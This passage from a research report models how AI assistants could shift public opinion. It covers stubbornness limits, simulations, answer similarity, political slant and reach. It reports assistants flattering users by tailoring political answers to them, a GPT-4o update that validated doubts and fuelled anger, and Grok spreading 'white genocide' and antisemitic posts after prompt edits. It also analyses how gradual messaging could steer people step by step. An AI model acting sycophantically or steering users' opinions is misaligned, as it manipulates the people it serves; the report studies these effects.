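w/(w + λ) × (ν − x̄).

How far the average opinion moves toward ν depends only on the ratio of the AI's weight to the weight of people's original opinions (their stubbornness). The influence of other people drops out because they are subject to the same two pulls. An AI with a weight of 0.01 moves the average halfway to ν if stubbornness is also 0.01. A small AI weight therefore limits the shift only if stubbornness is considerably larger.

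### Simulations on real networks

Influence on social media isn't balanced, not everybody uses an AI to write posts, and the measured edits aren't linear, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the model on real networks. The largest part of this work uses a portion of Twitter with 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. The simulated AI shifts opinions as Gemma did in the editing experiment. A randomly chosen share of users run all their posts through it, and the others write their own.

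When 60% of users relied on the AI, the average opinion on abortion always moved in the direction of Gemma's bias. The shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, and was largest when users had low stubbornness and the two sides were almost equal in size. In the simple formula with m = 0.95, that much amplification requires a stubbornness of about 0.06.

The figure of 8.9 is a ratio, so it doesn't give how far opinions moved. It also depends on untested assumptions about behaviour. In the simulation, AI users accept every edit, and readers take the edited post as the writer's true opinion. The editing experiment measured changes in texts, and nobody has observed the later steps on a real platform.

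### Stubbornness limits reach

The Hegselmann-Krause model sets no limit on how far a patient controller can lead people who are not near the ends of the scale. The Friedkin-Johnsen model does set one, and the proof takes only a few lines. Whatever a person hears during a stage, the weighted average is some number between 0 and 1. Their next opinion must therefore lie between

λ·xᵢ(0) and λ·xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ).

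Someone whose opinion starts at 0.3 with a stubbornness of 0.5 can never go below 0.15 or above 0.65. These limits hold for every strategy, including separate messages, any number of fake accounts and a campaign that never ends. They apply to populations of any size, and calculating them doesn't require a solver or an estimate of the influence weight.

Applied to the eleven voters of the benchmark, whose target runs from 0.375 to 0.625, it gives the following limits.

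| Stubbornness λ | Highest opinion a voter who starts at 0 can reach | Voters no controller can exceed, at any horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 |

Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, a controller can win all eleven voters in ten stages. If the voters have a stubbornness of 0.9, no controller can ever win more than the three who start inside the target. When stubbornness is below about 0.63, this kind of limit does not rule out any outcome in this example.

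The argument doesn't depend on a confidence radius. Adding one changes which opinions enter a person's average, but the average still lies between 0 and 1. A bounded-confidence model therefore has a reach limit if and only if its members keep a fixed share of their original opinions. So whether a limit exists depends on which model is chosen, before any parameters are measured.

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the speed of opinion change gives a population much less protection. At each stage, the average opinion moves a fixed share of the remaining distance to its long-run value. With m = 0.95, it completes 95% of the shift within 20 stages if λ is 0.1 and within five if λ is 0.5.

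### What happens if the anchor moves

The reach limit assumes that people's original opinions keep the same pull forever. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, Friedkin and Johnsen justified this by attributing the original opinions, or prejudices, to outside conditions that influenced the group in the past. An assistant that people have used for years could become one of those conditions. Younger people might form their first opinion on a question with its help, and older people might come to regard a shifted opinion as the one they always had.

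Suppose that λ is 0.5, m is 0.95 and ν starts 0.4 above the average, as in the table of long-run shifts. The average moves by 0.019 and stops. If people then treat their new opinions as their original ones, the process starts again and closes another 1/21 of the remaining gap. After ten resets the total shift is 0.154, and after 20 it is 0.249. Without resets, even an AI that replaced everything people hear with ν could move the average by only 0.2. With repeated resets, the model limits how fast the average approaches ν rather than how close it can get, and the speed depends on how often people reset.

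Stubbornness might also change with circumstances. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a variant in which people hold on to their original opinion less firmly the further it is from what they hear. λ can then fall to zero, in which case the proof of the reach limit fails. The simulated shifts towards the AI's bias were smaller when stubbornness fell more readily, so less stubbornness doesn't always increase the AI's influence. But the limit has to hold in the worst case, so it requires that stubbornness never fall below some minimum above zero.

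### Language models in the role of people

All the models so far reduce a conversation to a number. In another group of studies, language models play the people and argue in words. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, ran 50,000 simulated group discussions about 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. In each of seven rounds, a simulated person rates the statement on a five-point scale and gives a short reason, then hears another person's view and, in most conditions, an assistant's. Each person remembers the last four exchanges.

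The researchers told the assistant to agree, disagree or stay neutral. It received no information about the person, the person's latest answer, or a profile with details such as religion. They measured how much the final average rating differed from the average in discussions without an assistant.

In mixed groups, a neutral assistant with no information made a difference of 0.069 points. An assistant that disagreed made a difference of 0.123 points with no information and 0.211 with a profile. Profiles also made an agreeing assistant more influential, but added little to a neutral one's influence. Even 0.211 points is only about 5% of the scale's full range.

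A neutral assistant had more effect in groups of similar people, 0.123 points compared with 0.069. Grisold and Schneider suggest that such groups drift towards extremes on their own and the assistant pulls them back. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the measure ignores direction and random variation between two sets of discussions also produces a figure above zero. That variation could be larger in the groups of similar people, which had four members instead of seven.

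He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated a deliberate campaign. They gave 200 human-like agents the profiles of Reddit users and added 80 AI agents that always argued against the initial majority during 50 rounds of discussion. The table shows the share of human-like agents that ended on the AI agents' side.

| Topic | Without AI agents | With 80 AI agents | Change in percentage points |
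|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 |
| Abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |

The same campaign thus had a large effect on one topic and almost none on another. He and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker agreement on capitalism than on feminism. Their final figures don't fit that explanation well, because 89.4% ended in favour of capitalism without AI agents and only 79.5% in favour of feminism.

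The number of AI agents mattered less than how many people heard them. On abortion, adding 5 or 20 AI agents to a population of 200 had no detectable effect. But in a population of 50, a single AI agent that everyone could see raised the share on its side from 10.4% to 42.9%. An assistant that a whole population consults is closer to that single agent.

He and colleagues also removed the 80 agents partway through. Opinions largely went back after removal at round 10, but after removal at round 30 the share opposed to abortion stayed 5.5 points higher. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model with fixed anchors, opinions always return once the AI is gone, so a lasting shift would suggest that the anchors had moved. But the evidence is thin. He and colleagues describe removal at round 30 as equivalent to keeping the agents until the end, yet keeping them produced a 12.5-point shift in the main experiment,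 which had the same topic and numbers. Results may therefore vary a good deal from run to run.

### Why simulated people can't supply the numbers

A simulated population has tendencies of its own. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) cites an earlier finding that agents played by language models drift towards accurate information and agreement, whatever characters they are assigned. In the Brexit simulation, most profiles started out against, but without any AI agents, 81% of the human-like agents ended with no clear position. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that language models often revise their beliefs inconsistently when the evidence conflicts.

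*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents with the Friedkin-Johnsen equation plus a constant bias term. Like the invisible neighbor, this term adds a constant pull on everybody. A simulated "human-only" discussion may therefore already contain an AI's influence, and comparing it with a discussion that includes an AI then measures the effect of adding more. If the same kind of model plays both the assistant and its audience, the assistant may also produce the arguments its audience finds most convincing.

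The choice of language model affects the results too. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Opinions changed in different patterns with each of the two language models they used, although the networks had the same structure. In Grisold and Schneider's study, results from the three language models agreed fairly well on which kinds of assistant had the most influence, but the correlations between their results for individual statements were only 0.30 to 0.38.

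Such simulations are still useful for showing what could happen under stated assumptions and which effects are worth testing on people. Grisold and Schneider present their findings as hypotheses for this reason, and He and colleagues call theirs a proof of concept. But a stubbornness or influence weight estimated from simulated people describes the language model that plays them. The simulations also don't provide an upper bound on how far an assistant could steer opinion, because they try only a limited set of strategies. The Friedkin-Johnsen reach limit covers every strategy, but using it requires a value of λ from experiments on real people and evidence that their anchors stay fixed.

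## How similar are the answers that different users receive?

Opinion models assume a certain level of similarity between a speaker's messages, but for a real assistant, researchers have to measure how similar its answers are. That similarity determines whether millions of small shifts in opinion add up or cancel out.

### Why a shared slant never averages out

Suppose that using an assistant shifts user i's opinion on some question by

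sᵢ = μ + eᵢ.

Here μ is the shared slant, or the expected average shift across all users, and eᵢ is user i's deviation from it. The deviations have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Averaging over N users does not change μ, so a shared slant of half a percentage point contributes half a point to the average shift whether there are a thousand users or a billion.

Like the random message errors discussed earlier, the departures cancel only to the extent that they are independent. Let ρ be the correlation between the departures of any two users. The variance of the sum of all N departures is N variances of σ² each, plus N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the population's average shift:

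σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

The table gives results for 100 million users and an illustrative σ of 2 percentage points.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the average shift, in points | Independent users who would vary as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 100,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | about 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | about 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | about 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

For large N, the variance of the average is close to ρσ². With a correlation of 0.05, the average over 100 million users therefore varies about as much as the average over 20 independent users, and adding another 100 million would change almost nothing.

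All users share part of a departure, for instance because the current version of the assistant happens to lean one way on this question. The rest is individual and comes from the user's wording, the randomness in the answer and the user's own reaction. The correlation ρ is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. Once a version is in use, its shared part is fixed and its users can't tell it apart from μ, so ρ describes how uncertain an outsider should be about the next version or the next question.

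### How alike the texts are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as to write a motto or a product description. They had each of 25 language models answer every request 50 times, at settings that make the output fairly random. To compare two answers, they turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how closely the lists matched, with 1 for a perfect match.

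For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, shared whole phrases in their descriptions of a phone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity score of 0.8 means little without a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared their results only with random pairs of answers, which score between 0.1 and 0.2 because they are about different things. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of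 the effect remains.

They also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this is close to the worst case. Neither study collected answers from people, who might also say "river" more often than anything else. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much more similar the answers people get from an assistant are than those they would have heard from one another.

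A text similarity of 0.8 also doesn't imply a ρ of 0.8, because steering depends on the position an answer takes, not its wording. Two answers about abortion can share most of their vocabulary and reach opposite conclusions, or lean the same way without having a phrase in common.

### Political slant across companies

Most studies of political slant give language models a questionnaire, but the results may not predict how models would vote on actual policies. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass test. Timoneda also cites a study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

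A model's score on a political test may also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models three standard political tests, including 1,540 questions from Pew surveys, and varied only the identity of the person asking. According to Timoneda's summary, the models' liberal lean shrank when that person was a conservative. If a model infers what sort of person is asking even when the questionnaire doesn't say, its score partly reflects that inference.

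Timoneda tested six assistants from six companies and found that the similarity of their answers depended on the topic. When users revealed nothing about themselves, all six assistants averaged at least 9.6 on climate change, where 10 is the scientific consensus, and at least 9.7 on condemning Nazism. On abortion, GPT-5.5 usually gave a view, averaging 6.79 on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, while the other five declined at least 98% of the time.

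Competition between assistants helps only if their slants differ. Suppose K companies have equal shares of the users, with a correlation of ρ₁ between users of the same assistant and ρ₂ between users of different ones. About 1/K of all pairs use the same assistant, so the overall correlation is

ρ₁/K + ρ₂(1 − 1/K).

If there are three companies, with ρ₁ = 0.05 and ρ₂ = 0, the standard deviation in the example falls from 0.45 points to 0.26. If ρ₂ is also 0.05, the standard deviation stays at 0.45 points however many companies there are.

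Slants can spread between companies through overlapping training data, or through sources that several assistants consult. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) examines Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia whose articles come from xAI's language model. Wikipedia reports neutrally that the governor of Ohio signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia introduces him as a "longstanding pro-life advocate". Grokipedia opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and by March 2026 AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times. Through these citations, one company's model could affect another company's users, though a citation doesn't prove that the slant reached the answer.

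### Answers that follow the user

People who ask a political question usually already have views, and assistants respond to what they reveal of them. Assistants tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. One cause is training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

Timoneda measured how similar the answers to different users were in 7,500 conversations. The scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political position, which they revealed over several messages before asking a direct question and pressing twice for a straight answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, although both were also among the systems tested. The results hold with either model as the only judge, and the models' scores correlated at 0.74 with a human coder's on a sample.

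On abortion, four of the six assistants followed the user substantially when they took a position at all.

| Assistant | Share of answers that declined to take a position | Lowest average for any group of users | Highest average for any group of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |

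Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position every time. Whether Claude declined depended on the user, as it took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else.

The assistants mostly stop following the user's view when evidence or a moral norm settles the question. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong climate sceptics and strong believers in the science almost the same answer, with averages less than 0.2 points apart. Grok averaged 6.78 for the sceptics and 8.35 for the believers. All six assistants followed the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which suggests that their restraint on politics comes from how companies train and instruct them rather than an inability to adapt.

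In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. When the researchers described the user as liberal or conservative, the gap between the answers ranged from 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6.

A user's choice of words can also reveal a position. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models the same question about "undocumented migrants" and about "illegal immigrants", and made similar swaps on other topics. Models with downloadable weights switched sides on the issue in 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 4.2% for closed models.

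These adjustments don't cancel even if the two sides are equally large. Wording and assumptions from one side, roughly the liberal one, moved answers 0.74 points from those given to a neutral survey question, while wording and assumptions from the other side moved them only 0.23 points in the opposite direction. If half of all users phrased their questions each way, the average answer would be about a quarter of a point to the liberal side of the neutral one. So part of the shared slant can come from the assistant adapting its answers to the user.

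An assistant that knows more about a user can follow that user's views more closely. In Timoneda's conversations, DeepSeek's replies tracked the user's position about three times as strongly after the fourth political statement as after the first. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that memory of past conversations will align answers further with the user's existing beliefs, but they offer no measurements.

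### Whether following the user weakens steering

It seems natural to regard sycophancy as the opposite of steering, since an assistant that agrees with everybody moves nobody. But the answers in the table don't simply repeat the user's view. They lie between that view and something else, and a simple formula separates the two. Let the answer to a user with opinion xᵢ be

k·xᵢ + (1 − k)·ν,

where k is how strongly the assistant follows the user and ν is the opinion it would express without following at all.

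If strongly conservative users stand at 0 on the abortion scale and strongly liberal ones at 10, GPT-5.5's averages correspond to a k of 0.36 and a ν of about 7.5. Grok 4.3's correspond to a k of 0.40 and a ν of about 0.1, for the minority of questions on which it took a position. Both assistants' answers follow the user's views to a similar degree, but GPT-5.5 pulls towards the liberal end of the scale and Grok 4.3 towards the conservative end. These figures are rough, partly because real users probably hold less extreme views than 0 and 10, which would make k larger.

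With an influence weight of w, this answer moves the user by

w(1 − k)(ν − xᵢ).

Following therefore has the same effect as reducing the weight from w to w(1 − k), as long as the user listens to answers however far they are from the user's own view. Under DeGroot's rule, this only delays the population's arrival at ν. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, it also reduces the average's long-run movement, as a fraction of the distance to ν, from w/(w + λ) to w(1 − k)/(w(1 − k) + λ).

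Bounded confidence adds an opposite effect. The message is only (1 − k) times as far from the user as ν is, so it falls within the confidence radius ε of any user up to ε/(1 − k) from ν.

| How strongly answers follow the user (k) | Pull at a given distance, for a user who listens | Long-run shift, as a share of the distance to ν (w = λ = 0.1) | Furthest user whom the message reaches (ε = 0.15) |
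|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w | 50% | 0.15 from ν |
| 0.36 | 0.64w | 39% | 0.23 from ν |
| 0.8 | 0.2w | 17% | 0.75 from ν |
| 1 | none | 0% | everyone, without effect |

An assistant that states ν outright never affects a user who is 0.5 away from ν and has a radius of 0.15. With k = 0.8, the assistant's answer is 0.1 from the user's opinion, which is within the radius, so it influences them. If w is 0.1 and nobody else has any influence, the user's distance from ν shrinks by 2% per stage and falls below 0.05 after 114 stages. By then the user has changed sides on many questions without ever hearing an opinion more than 0.1 from their own.

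Following the user weakens steering if people have no confidence radius. If they do have one, it slows the steering of people already close to the target view but makes it possible to steer those further away. A sycophantic assistant therefore unintentionally resembles the best bounded-confidence strategies, but it is less efficient because its answers aren't chosen to fall at the edge of the listener's radius.

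This reasoning assumes that the answer lies between the user's view and ν. An answer more extreme than the user's view pushes that view outward. If such answers moved half the population up by 2 points and the other half down by 2, the average would not change, but the two halves would be 4 points further apart. The variance formula describes only the average, so it would not capture this divergence.

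### Changes that reach everyone at once

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o update released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made ChatGPT noticeably more inclined to please its users. Its answers validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

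OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

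The update raised k in the formula for everybody, though nobody measured by how much or how it affected people's opinions. OpenAI had evidence that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but not that it does so in general. Its remedies included more personalisation, on the grounds that one default can't suit so many people. That would make answers less alike and could also make them follow users more closely.

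The changes to Grok, xAI's assistant on the social network X, mostly altered ν. They were edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. A company can rewrite this prompt within minutes, without retraining the model. On May 14, 2025, someone at xAI edited it without permission, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. The new text "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement quoted by IT-Online.

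Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI blamed a code update on the evening of July 7, in a statement that appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. According to KEYT, a California television station, the change was active for 16 hours and brought in old instructions. Grok was not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and it was to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. The second instruction applied to all conversations, but it made Grok's answers depend more on the user.

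xAI publishes its system prompts, but the programmer Simon Willison found that the wording about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the published history. Outsiders who rely on such records may not know which instructions are in force.

A prompt steers opinions imprecisely. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its prompt. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. But FlowingData (2025) quotes the newspaper as reporting that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A version of Grok for businesses that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

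Different users can also receive similar answers without anyone instructing the model to give them. In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes responded to "What do you think?" by searching for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said on the subject. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and so looked for its maker's. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI called this undesirable and changed the prompt. While this behavior lasted, Musk's public posts could affect the answers to many users at once.

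A new version of a model can change the answers for some users and not others. Timoneda ran the abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and repeated them with Grok 4.3 in July. When Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. Both versions gave conservative users conservative answers. An audit that tracked only the overall average would have found little change, because that average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72 when every refusal was counted as a neutral 5.

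### One rule, many messages

An assistant is therefore a mixture of the two kinds of controller. The company sets one rule for everybody, consisting of the trained model and its instructions, but the answers it produces depend on what can be inferred about each user. Most assistants give users effectively the same message on climate change, while GPT-5.5 gives different users different messages on abortion.

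An assistant's answers are partly the same for all users and partly tailored to each one. An upper limit on its influence has to treat these answers as separate messages, so the maxima proven for a campaign speaker, who sends everyone the same message, don't apply. A limit for fully separate messages covers this case, but it is somewhat higher than an assistant could reach, because an assistant knows only what its users have revealed.

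An unplanned slant is much weaker than a controller because it has no target and doesn't adjust its messages as opinions move. Audits can estimate its ν and k, and the variance formula gives a rough idea of how large the shift might be before anyone has measured it. But the 0.45 points in the example is a typical result of chance, not an upper bound. If an assistant can move each user by 2 points, someone who controls it can try to move them all in the same direction. If that works, the average moves by 2 points, whatever ρ was before.

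Outsiders often cannot tell whether an assistant's influence is deliberate or unintended. Timoneda notes that the data show Grok's answers changing between versions, but not whether xAI intended the changes, and nobody can query Grok 3 any longer to investigate. An assistant can also switch from one kind of influence to the other overnight, as Grok did when somebody edited its prompt in May 2025. An upper bound that assumed good intentions, or no intentions at all, would then no longer hold.

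## Whom an assistant reaches, and what passes between people

The campaign speaker's message reaches every voter within range at every stage, and the voters then influence one another. An assistant, by contrast, replies to the person who asked, on a topic that person chose. How far the assistant can move a population depends on who asks, how often and about what, and on how much of its answers they pass on to others.

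### How many people ask, and how often

ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion active users in 2026 after adding 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users who don't soon give up send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

Even so, about half of American adults don't use a chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey from February, 49% used one and 24% did so at least daily. Two thirds of the non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

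Fewer people turn to assistants for politics. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of adults did so before the November midterms. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, a Korean article about the same survey, adds that 40% of this group, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote.

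The share of people who say they get news from chatbots depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. In February, 13% of American adults said they used chatbots to get news. When Pew Research Center offered "rarely" as an answer in August 2025, 25% said they did so at least rarely. Worldwide, weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), but only 1% of people call AI their main source. Press Gazette notes no such rise in Britain or the United States, although Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a small American increase since 2025.

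Users also rarely discuss politics with Claude. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* analyses data for April and May 2026 released by Anthropic, Claude's developer. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were mainly about politics or public records, the same share as home furnishing. At that rate, someone who has two conversations a day would have fewer than four a year that are mainly about these topics. The count probably misses contested questions that come up in homework or speech drafts.

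A controller shifts opinion much more slowly when its messages reach only some people. With a confidence radius of 0.15 and an influence weight of 0.1, moving a united population by 0.3 takes 20 stages if everyone hears every message, but about 230 if only 8% hear them and the rest follow indirectly. This still assumes that the 8% hear a message at every stage, which is probably far more often than most people ask an assistant about politics.

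### The user picks the topic and the moment

The controller in the campaign problem can act without being asked, whereas an assistant typically responds to a question. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, photographed a ballot with dozens of local contests and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude at first declined to answer, and she made her question more specific. ChatGPT's users also start with their own questions. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), seeking information and clarification is the largest category of use outside work.

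Losing control of the timing can make a strategy fail. In the example of six people with a radius of 0.2, a controller won all six by staying silent for four updates and then stating 0.5 three times. If nobody asks at the first of those three stages, the two middle people lose contact, and by stage 7 the population is split into two groups near 0.41 and 0.59, both outside the target. The score falls from six to zero, although one more message would bring everybody to 0.5.

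An upper bound that allows for silence also covers an assistant that has to wait, because waiting is then one of the permitted strategies. The bounds for the eleven voters don't allow for silence. Hegselmann and colleagues require the controller to send a message at every stage, and their voters' opinions start so close together that at least one voter hears it wherever the controller places it. To cover an assistant, the calculation would have to let the controller choose, for each voter, to send nothing.

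Waiting for the user to ask also helps the assistant influence them. People are likely to ask about things they haven't made up their minds on, and they want an answer. A voter who asks about an obscure local office and has heard nothing else might give the answer a weight close to 1. An influence weight estimated from people who did not ask for a message may therefore be too low for people who did.

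People also ask these questions more often shortly before decisions. Free Systems compared eight states that held primary elections in May with 22 that held them later, and found that the primaries raised politics' share of Claude conversations by about 20%. The timing matters because the campaign problem counts only the opinions people hold at the last stage. But only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an explanation.

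An explanation can still favour one side by leaving things out. Lee reports an audit by States United, a non-profit, in which ChatGPT omitted the list of candidates from 88.9% of its answers about candidates for governor. The opinion models can represent an omission only as a shift in the stated opinion.

### AI text that reaches people who did not ask for it

Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their ordinary results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults see them at least sometimes. In Pew's February survey, 60% said they read them. Since 49% used chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot.

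A search summary reaches only people who searched for its topic, and Google withholds summaries from some searches about breaking news, according to the Reuters Institute. But many searchers wanted a list of links and got an answer as well, so counting only chatbot users understates an AI company's reach.

Non-users can also receive an assistant's opinion from other people. Guingrich and colleagues describe how this might happen through belief offloading, which means relying on an outside source, here an AI system, to form, keep or revise a belief. It differs from asking an assistant to collect arguments and then making up one's own mind. Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions:

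1. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of how the system presented or recommended it.
2. The person then reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. The belief lasts and continues to guide the person in other situations.

In one of their examples, a citizen asks an AI whether a policy is justified, repeats its framing in discussions with others, and eventually helps shift what the group believes. A belief that meets the third condition would act like a moved anchor in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, so it could weaken the limit that stubbornness places on reach.

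People who would dismiss a chatbot's answer because they distrust AI might still accept the same claim from a friend who presents it as their own view. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

There is little evidence that people do pass such changes on. Guingrich and colleagues offer a theory without measurements, and they leave open whether beliefs from an AI spread differently from beliefs people get from one another. Surveys give only a rough idea of how many people could pass them on. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56% of American adults said they never use chatbots for information about politics, which leaves at most about 44% who could pass on a political answer they had asked for.

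Influence from other sources can also reach the user through the assistant. Of the 8% who used chatbots for election information, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere. These users receive a claim from a friend or a newspaper together with the assistant's verdict on it. This resembles the invisible neighbour of Tsirtsis and colleagues, except that the assistant changes what the listener hears only after the speaker has finished.

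### How contact between people spreads and dilutes an effect

The Friedkin-Johnsen model gives a rough idea of how much spillover could matter. Let q be the share of people who use an assistant. The assistant always states the opinion ν, and its users give it the weight w at every stage. Everybody has the same stubbornness λ and otherwise hears the population's average opinion, X. Users and non-users start with the same average, x̄. In the long run, their average opinions are

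users: λ·x̄ + w·ν + (1 − λ − w)·X

non-users: λ·x̄ + (1 − λ)·X.

X is the average of these two, weighted by q and 1 − q. Solving for it gives

X − x̄ = qw/(qw + λ) × (ν − x̄).

Without contact between people, users would move w/(w + λ) of the distance to ν and non-users would not move, so the average would move by only q·w/(w + λ) of that distance. The table compares the two cases for w = λ = 0.1, with each shift given as a share of the distance to ν.

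| Share who use the assistant | Everyone, without contact | Everyone, with contact | Users, with contact | Non-users, with contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 7% | 16% | 7% |
| 49% | 25% | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | – |

Contact between people therefore weakens the assistant's effect on each user but spreads it to people who don't use it. With 8% using the assistant, each user moves 16% of the way instead of 50%, because friends who don't use it hold them back. But those friends also move, and they are so numerous that the average shift across the population nearly doubles. An experiment that measures only the users would miss most of the total shift.

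Infrequent use reduces all these figures. If users consult the assistant at only one stage in ten, chosen at random, w falls to a tenth of its value on average, and the shift when 8% of the population are users drops from 7% to 0.8%.

Whether non-users limit the assistant's reach again depends on stubbornness. If λ is zero, the formula gives the whole distance to ν for any q above zero, so a few users would eventually be enough to move everyone to ν. If λ is 0.5, w can be at most 0.5, and the averages in the table are upper limits for this simple population, however persuasive the assistant is.

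Chatbot users are not a random sample of the population. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers get news from chatbots, compared with 7% of people who follow the news once a day. Use is also above average on the far left (16%) and the far right (15%). If these people talk about politics more than others do, q should be their share of what everyone hears, which could be well above their share of the population. But they may also hold their views more firmly, and if they talk mostly to one another, less of the assistant's effect reaches everyone else. In a model with a confidence radius, users whose views move too far from their friends' views stop influencing them.

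### Several speakers at once

An assistant competes with many other sources. Across 48 countries and territories, 54% of people get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news websites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). In a May 2026 poll of American voters, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15% planned to get political information from chatbots and 68% were likely to use news articles.

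Adding a second speaker to the Friedkin-Johnsen model shows why direction matters. If everybody hears both speakers, the average settles at

X = (λ·x̄ + w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂)/(λ + w₁ + w₂).

Suppose the original average is 0.5, the first speaker always states 1, and λ and both weights are 0.1.

| Opinion of the second speaker | Where the average settles |
|---|---|
| No second speaker | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
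| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.83 |

The limit of 0.75, calculated for the first speaker alone, is too high if the second speaker pulls the other way or stays neutral, and too low for the two together if they agree. But if the second speaker only takes half of the first one's audience and the two agree, the result is still 0.75.

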